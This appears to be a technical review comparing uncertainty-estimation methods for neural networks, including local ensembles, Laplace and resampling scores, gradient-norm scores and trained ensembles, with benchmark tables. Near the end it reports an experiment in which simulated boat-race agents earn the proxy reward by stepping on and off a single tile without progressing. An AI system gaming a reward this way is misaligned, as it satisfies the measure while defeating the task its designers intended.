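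| Training method | Uses context labels | Context cues | Gist | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0.865 | 0.826 | 0.691 |
| CVaR (focus on the highest losses) | No | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.703 |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 0.905 | 0.849 | 0.744 |
| Group DRO (focus on the worst group) | Yes | 0.911 | 0.849 | 0.929 |

The groups are the four combinations of object and main cue, each present or absent. Methods given the group labels during training do clearly better on the first criterion, while CVaR, which has to infer the difficult cases from the losses, does little better than standard training. Madras and Zemel conclude that access to such information matters more than the choice of algorithm. They did not test local ensembles, but the score has the same limitation as CVaR because it uses only the model and its training data, which do not identify the misleading cue.

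Group DRO's advantage over standard training is about 0.24 on Waterbirds but at most 0.05 on the natural photographs, and Madras and Zemel warn that artificial datasets may exaggerate how well such methods work. This warning is also relevant to the face experiment, because the CelebA task is artificial too, and more extreme, since its training data contain no counterexamples. In natural photographs the correlation between an object and its surroundings is imperfect, and standard training still ranks most hard examples correctly.

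### Choosing which examples to label

Madras and colleagues also tested the score in active learning, where a model's developers choose which unlabelled examples to have labelled next. If underdetermined predictions show where a model lacks information, labels for those inputs should help it most. They used MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing images, and started with twenty labelled images, two from each class. In each round they trained a small network, scored 500 random unlabelled images with the loss version of the score, and added the ten highest-scoring images and their labels to the training set.

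After about 100 rounds, or roughly 1,000 labels, choosing images by the score produced lower error than choosing them at random on both datasets, and the advantage grew over time. Random selection was the only baseline. An obvious second one would have been choosing the images on which the network was least confident, since the loss version of the score behaved so much like MaxProb on the faces. The experiment used a cutoff of only m = 10, and higher values brought no improvement. Without a comparison at m = 0, it isn't clear that removing steep directions helped.

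In the 2021 revision, Madras and colleagues present the experiment more tentatively, as a test of the hypothesis that the most useful images may be among the most underspecified. A textbook for physicists, *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), goes further than either version by crediting them with building a much smaller training set that is similarly informative. However, they compared their selection only with random selections of the same size, not with the full training set.

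MNIST and FashionMNIST have no planted shortcut, and a shortcut would make failures harder to detect. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows this with a simple classifier that treats points near its decision boundary as uncertain. When the training data contain a misleading correlation, the classifier is confident and wrong over a large region, and active learning never selects points there for labeling. The paper finds the same problem with a Bayesian logistic regression. The loss version of the local ensemble score can fail in the same way, because its first factor is close to zero for confident predictions.

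### Phases of matter and quantum circuits

Dawid and colleagues applied the loss version to a network with 720 parameters that classifies states of a chain of interacting particles. The particles spread evenly along the chain when the interaction is weak and settle into an alternating pattern when it is strong. The researchers created out-of-distribution inputs by taking some test states and randomly shuffling the 924 numbers that describe each one.

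Every shuffled state had a higher score than its neighbours, the unshuffled states with similar interaction strengths. Confidence, measured by the loss on the network's own predicted label, missed several of the shuffled states. The network was even more confident on one of them than on its neighbours. The second factor in the loss score therefore clearly added information to the first here.

The result is less conclusive about the network's real mistakes, which were on ordinary states in a band just beyond the transition. Scores were higher on that side, but they were also raised for many states the network classified correctly, and fell to near zero only deep inside the patterned phase. Because scores varied among ordinary states, a single threshold might not separate them from the shuffled ones, even though each shuffled state stood out from its neighbours.

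Besides the correlation test on irises, Kempkes and colleagues tried the score on quantum circuits that classified two types of clothing from FashionMNIST. When they rotated the test images, the average score rose with the angle, so the score responds to a shift in the data. But an average over many images does not show how reliably the score would flag any one of them. In another test, they added the random error that comes from estimating a circuit's output with a limited number of measurements. At most noise levels, the average score over ten circuits distinguished inputs inside and outside the training range more accurately than the spread of the circuits' predictions did.

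They also repeated the sine-curve experiment and then replaced the curve with a straight line. Circuits of this kind compute sums of sines and cosines, so outside the training range they predicted the sine curve well and the straight line badly. The average score was high there in both cases. Rejecting every high-scoring prediction would have avoided the errors on the straight line, but would also have discarded good predictions on the sine curve.

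## Which parameter changes an uncertainty score should count

The local ensemble score counts parameter changes in flat directions, all equally, and ignores changes in steep ones. Other scores use the same prediction gradient g and a similar matrix of curvatures but count different changes. Most of them have the form

Σⱼ wⱼ (ξⱼᵀg)²

where (ξⱼᵀg)² is the squared component of the gradient along eigenvector ξⱼ, and wⱼ is the weight given to that direction. For the squared local ensemble score, the weight is 0 for the m steepest directions and 1 for the rest. The table applies four choices of weights to the two-parameter example, which has one steep direction (eigenvalue 10) and one flat direction (eigenvalue 0).

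| New input | Flat directions only (m = 1) | Laplace, damping 0.1 | Resampling, damping 0.1 | Whole gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 18 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |

The Laplace and resampling columns use an assumed variance of 1 for the noise in the training labels. Another approach is to train several networks and measure their disagreement directly.

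### Inverse curvature and damping

Madras and colleagues count only flat directions because they want to isolate underdetermination. All the best-fitting models agree at (3, 3), so a contribution from the steep direction would raise the score there without reflecting any underdetermination. Their method also requires only the directions of the large eigenvalues, not precise estimates of the small ones.

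The Laplace approximation covers more of the possible error in a prediction. It treats the training loss as the negative logarithm of a probability distribution over parameters, and replaces that distribution with a Gaussian centred on the trained model, with covariance H⁻¹. The variance of the linearized prediction is then gᵀH⁻¹g, so wⱼ = 1/λⱼ, and steep directions get a small but nonzero weight. At (3, 3), label noise leaves error in the estimated sum θ₁ + θ₂, which gives the prediction a variance of 18/10 = 1.8, while the local ensemble score is 0. An estimate of how far off the prediction might be needs to include this variance.

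Resampling scores also use the inverse Hessian. The best-known is RUE, which Schulam and Saria introduced in 2019. It estimates how much a prediction would change if the training set were a slightly different sample. To avoid retraining, it uses influence functions, which multiply a training example's loss gradient by −H⁻¹ to approximate the effect of giving that example more weight.

Near-zero eigenvalues break both methods, because the formulas divide by them. In the example, the plain Laplace variance at (1, −1) is 2/0. If rounding error turned the zero into 0.001, the variance would be 2,000. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 would give 20,000, and −0.001 would give −2,000, which is impossible for a variance. Yet all of these eigenvalues describe effectively the same flat direction. Madras and colleagues regard a nearly singular Hessian as evidence of underdetermination, not just a numerical problem.

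The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number α to every eigenvalue before inverting. In Bayesian terms, α is the precision (one over the variance) of a Gaussian prior on each parameter, so damping of 0.1 gives a prior variance of 10. The variance of 20 at (1, −1) is this prior variance multiplied by the squared gradient component, 2, with no contribution from the data.

Damping also brings the Laplace score close to the local ensemble score. Multiplying all Laplace scores by α leaves their ranking unchanged and gives the weights

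wⱼ = α / (λⱼ + α)

With α = 0.1, the three scores become 0.18, 0.505 and 2, close to the 0, 0.5 and 2 of the flat-directions score. With α = 1,000, they are 17.8, 1.0 and 2.0, nearly the same as the whole-gradient column. So α works much like the cutoff m, except that the weights fall gradually as the eigenvalue grows, reaching half when it equals α. Miani and colleagues also point out that both methods assign the most variance to directions with zero eigenvalues. Both also assume that parameters vary equally in every perfectly flat direction.

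Damped resampling scores behave differently. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (Nodet and George, 2026) derives two close relatives of RUE. The simpler one estimates the variance that label noise causes, with weights proportional to λⱼ/(λⱼ + α)², which is zero in a perfectly flat direction. In the example, every training gradient points along (1, 1), so resampling the data can change the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but never the difference. The score at (1, −1) is therefore 0, even though the training data don't constrain the prediction there at all. Resampling measures sensitivity to the sample, so it can't detect an arbitrary choice that the sample doesn't affect.

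In real networks this blind spot is only partial, because gradients for unfamiliar inputs overlap with those for familiar ones. Nodet and George removed one class of image from the training data and gave another class random labels. Their simpler score detected the missing class with an AUC of 0.80 on MNIST and 0.69 on FashionMNIST. Their second score, which also allows for noise that varies between inputs, detected the randomly labelled class with AUCs of 0.92 and 0.80 respectively.

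### Using the whole gradient

In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) ignore curvature. They assume that all parameters vary equally and independently, which reduces the variance of the prediction to ‖g‖², the squared length of the whole gradient. This is the squared local ensemble score with m = 0. Computing it requires one backward pass and no training data.

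Grünefeld and colleagues' main practical argument is that estimating curvature requires training data, which outsiders rarely have for a large language model. They would have to estimate its curvature from other text. The parameters used by that text would then look well determined, and the rest would look poorly determined. To measure the effect, Grünefeld and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort messages into 20 newsgroups. They compared several scores with one that used curvature from all the topics. A score using the whole gradient ranked test messages almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.979), while scores using curvature from a single group of topics agreed slightly less closely (0.920 to 0.962). The single-group scores also systematically understated uncertainty on their own topics.

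Heavy damping could explain some of this agreement, because it pushes any Laplace score towards a measure of the whole gradient. Using a representative sample of all the topics also distorted the average uncertainty per topic less than ignoring curvature did. The argument is therefore strong for outsiders who lack the training data, but weaker for a developer who has it. Madras and colleagues assume access to that data.

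They argue on theoretical grounds that nearly all the eigenvalues of a large network's Hessian are close to zero, so the damped inverse Hessian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. This is true of the matrix, but the score may still differ from the one a multiple of the identity would give. Steep directions arise from the gradients of training examples, so the gradient at an ordinary input may lie largely within them, as it does at (3, 3). Removing a few thousand directions out of a billion could then remove much of that gradient's length.

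Grünefeld and colleagues tested their whole-gradient score on problems small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples plausible parameter settings instead of approximating their distribution with a Gaussian. Across six classification problems, the rank correlation between the score and the sampled variance ranged from 0.44 to 0.99, and the Laplace approximation did hardly better. On a nonlinear regression problem, the Laplace approximation reached 0.97 and the score only 0.81. Both methods linearize the network, so the researchers attribute the gap to the score ignoring curvature.

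The classification results may make both methods look better than they are. The gradient of a probability q is q(1 − q) times the gradient of its log-odds, and this factor is largest near the decision boundary regardless of the curvature. A series of networks with 12 to about a million parameters provides better evidence for the theoretical argument. The correlation fell at intermediate sizes and recovered to 0.87 for the largest.

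### Question answering with language models

Grünefeld and colleagues then used the score to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They tested two Llama models, OLMo and Phi-4, which all have billions of parameters but are small by current standards. The questions came from TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA, which invites common misconceptions. The epistemic score is the squared length of the gradient of the average probability that the model gives to the tokens in its answer. The aleatoric score is the average of p(1 − p) over those tokens, where p is each token's probability.

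| Score | AUC, TriviaQA | AUC, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (whole gradient) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Aleatoric | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| P(True): the model assesses its own answer | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy: variation in meaning among sampled answers | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The epistemic score alone is barely better than guessing. Adding it to the aleatoric score brought a statistically significant but small gain on TruthfulQA, from 0.60 to 0.63, and no significant gain on TriviaQA. Results also varied by model, with the epistemic score alone reaching 0.63 on TruthfulQA for Phi-4.

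Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model may be equally confident in correct and incorrect facts, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to correctness on TriviaQA. The formula makes this problem worse because it gives even more weight to low-confidence predictions than the loss version of the local ensemble score does. Its factor q²(1 − q)² is almost 600 times as large at 60% confidence as at 99%. They also trained a classifier to predict correctness from the scores of three models, and it did no better than chance on the fourth. They conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough to assess individual answers. They did not try removing steep directions, so it is unknown whether the local ensemble score would do better on these models.

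### Dependence on parameter scaling

All the scores that treat parameter changes of equal size as equally plausible depend on the units of the parameters. Suppose we replace θ₂ in the two-parameter example with 10φ and train φ instead. The model can still represent the same functions, but the prediction gradient becomes (x₁, 10x₂) and the flat direction becomes (10, −1)/√101. At the input (1, −1), the local ensemble score rises from 1.41 to 20/√101 ≈ 1.99.

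The score rises because a step of length one along the new flat direction changes θ₁ and θ₂ by 0.995 each, in opposite directions, compared with 0.707 before. At (3, 3) the score is still zero, since rescaling can't make a determined prediction underdetermined. The ranking also stays the same here, because there is only one flat direction and all scores grow by the same factor.

With two flat directions, rescaling a parameter can change how inputs rank. Suppose a model has two more features, x₃ and x₄, that are always zero in training. If the other features are zero, an input with x₃ = 1 scores 1 and an input with x₄ = 2 scores 2. Writing θ₃ as 10φ raises the first score to 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

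The whole gradient is even more sensitive to rescaling. In the two-parameter example, its squared length at (1, −1) rises from 2 to 101, but stays at 1 for the input (1, 0). The plain Laplace variance doesn't change under rescaling if the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues, because the changes in the gradient and the Hessian cancel. Damping breaks this invariance. With α still at 0.1, the damped Laplace variance at (1, −1) rises from 20 to about 40. A Bayesian can fix this by rescaling the prior along with the parameter, but then has to justify the original prior.

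This matters in practice because a network's weights have no natural scale. In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights into and out of a hidden unit can change the gradient without changing the function. Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, avoid choosing a covariance for the weights by modelling uncertainty in the network's internal activations, but they then have to choose how to measure similarity between activations.

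### Comparisons on out-of-distribution inputs

Most direct comparisons measure how well the scores detect out-of-distribution inputs. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that this is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty, which depends on which parameter settings remain plausible, not just on distance from the training data. For example, a linear classifier can't be very uncertain about an input far from its decision boundary, however unfamiliar the input is. The two-parameter example supports their argument. The input (3, 3) is outside the training range, so a benchmark would count the whole gradient's high score as correct and the local ensemble's low score as an error, even though the models agree on that input.

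Still, users want warnings about unfamiliar inputs, and models that agree can all be wrong. Out-of-distribution tests are a reasonable measure of how well a score provides such warnings, but they are much weaker evidence about which score measures underdetermination best.

Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared local ensembles with their own method, SCOD, on three regression and three classification tasks. SCOD uses damped weights and measures the expected change in the network's whole output distribution. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives and has no negative eigenvalues. One task trained a network on red wines and used white wines as the unfamiliar inputs. Another, TaxiNet, trained a network on images that a wing-mounted camera took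 on clear mornings, and used images from other times of day and other weather as the unfamiliar inputs.

Local ensembles took about as much computation to run as SCOD but had lower AUCs on many of the tasks, especially with large models and datasets such as TaxiNet's 50,000 training images. SCOD often matched or beat an ensemble of five separately trained networks. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their method simply estimates the steep directions better than small-batch Hessian estimates do. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether damped weights are better than a cutoff.

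They also found that counting only the parameters in the last few layers often improved detection. Nodet and George found the opposite for detecting misclassified images. On a ResNet, their second score had an AUC of 0.86 with all layers and 0.82 with only the last layer. So the best choice of parameters may depend on what the score is for.

Miani and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of the weights. Their method, Sketched Lanczos, computes a local ensemble score from the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, which for standard losses is essentially the Fisher matrix. To save memory, it compresses each Lanczos vector with a random projection, called a sketch, and then makes the compressed vectors orthogonal. For p parameters, k directions and sketches of length s, it stores at most 4p + s(k + 1) numbers instead of pk. Miani and colleagues gave every method a memory budget of 3p numbers,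 enough for three uncompressed directions or three trained networks.

| Training data / unfamiliar data | Parameters | Sketched Lanczos | Local ensemble (Gauss–Newton) | Local ensemble (Hessian) | Low-rank Laplace | Trained ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST / FashionMNIST | 15,000 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 40,000 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
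| CIFAR-10 / SVHN (house numbers) | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| CelebA / Food-101 | 4 million | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| ImageNet / eight held-out classes (average) | 200 million | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 | Not run |

The Gauss–Newton local ensemble and the low-rank Laplace method have the same AUC on the first four rows, as expected, since both give the few stored steep directions a weight near zero and treat all the other directions alike. Sketched Lanczos usually does better because it can remove many more directions. At least in this setting, the number of directions removed matters more than the choice between a cutoff and inverse curvature.

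In the first row of the table, all four local methods gave clothing images lower uncertainty scores than the digits the network had learned from, which is a reason for caution about the whole approach. The trained ensemble separated the two almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, however, only the trained ensemble did worse than guessing.

The table has no whole-gradient column, but a related result suggests that gradient length can help with this task. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the loss tends to curve more sharply for out-of-distribution images than for familiar ones. An image's total curvature is roughly its squared gradient length, weighted by how unsure the network is.

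### Separately trained networks

Training several networks can find solutions that small changes to one network may never reach. Shared shortcuts, like those suspected in the face experiment, limit this advantage. But where the solutions differ, a trained ensemble samples them directly and needs no assumption about parameter units.

Nodet and George compared their scores with an ensemble of ten networks at detecting misclassified images among ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. The ensemble did modestly better than their second score, with an AUC of 0.88 versus 0.86 for a ResNet and 0.80 versus 0.75 for a vision transformer. For the transformer, training the ensemble took hours and computing the score took minutes.

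Combining the two approaches ranked below a plain ensemble, on average, for ensembles of 20 networks in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025). Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues used image, text and molecular data. They trained each type of network 30 times, formed ensembles of 2 to 20, and added local uncertainty around each member with three methods, including a Laplace approximation of the last layer. They then ranked five methods, including plain training, by the log-probability assigned to the correct answers on ordinary test data. For single networks, plain training ranked last on average (a mean rank of 4.6) and the best local method ranked first (1.4). For ensembles of 20, the plain ensemble ranked first (2.2), and the methods with local uncertainty had mean ranks between 3.1 and 3.6.

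The local methods kept a slight advantage at detecting out-of-distribution inputs but made worse predictions on ordinary ones. Shrinking the local uncertainty usually improved the large ensembles, which suggests that this uncertainty was too wide. Jordahn and colleagues list several possible reasons, including crude Gaussian approximations and dependence on how the parameters are scaled. They did not test a score that counts only flat directions, but their results favour local methods for someone with one network and plain ensembles for someone who can train ten.

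Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption that a network's neighbourhood contains only minor variations. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, they take a small step in a flat direction, use gradient descent to restore the original outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and repeat. When the outputs drift too far, they recompute the Hessian, since directions that were flat at the start may no longer be flat.

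They applied this to a vision transformer with 22 million parameters and steered the walk towards different internal representations. After its weights had changed by only 1.3%, the model's representations were less similar to the original's than those of any independently trained model they compared. ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. In small recurrent networks, even unsteered walks produced representations about as different from the original's as those of networks trained from other seeds.

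Models with different representations can still make the same predictions. The method deliberately preserves the outputs on its chosen inputs, but behaviour on other inputs can change. In a simulated boat race, Huang and colleagues started from agents that followed the track and searched for ones that behaved differently but earned the same proxy reward. In three of ten runs, the resulting agent stepped on and off a single tile to collect the reward and made no progress around the track.

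So important alternatives can lie close to a trained network, at least when a search steers towards them. This weakens the argument that only separate training can find them, although the method may still miss distant solutions. The result does not show that the local ensemble score detects these alternatives, because the score uses only the gradient and Hessian at the starting point, and the walks needed repeated corrections to their direction.
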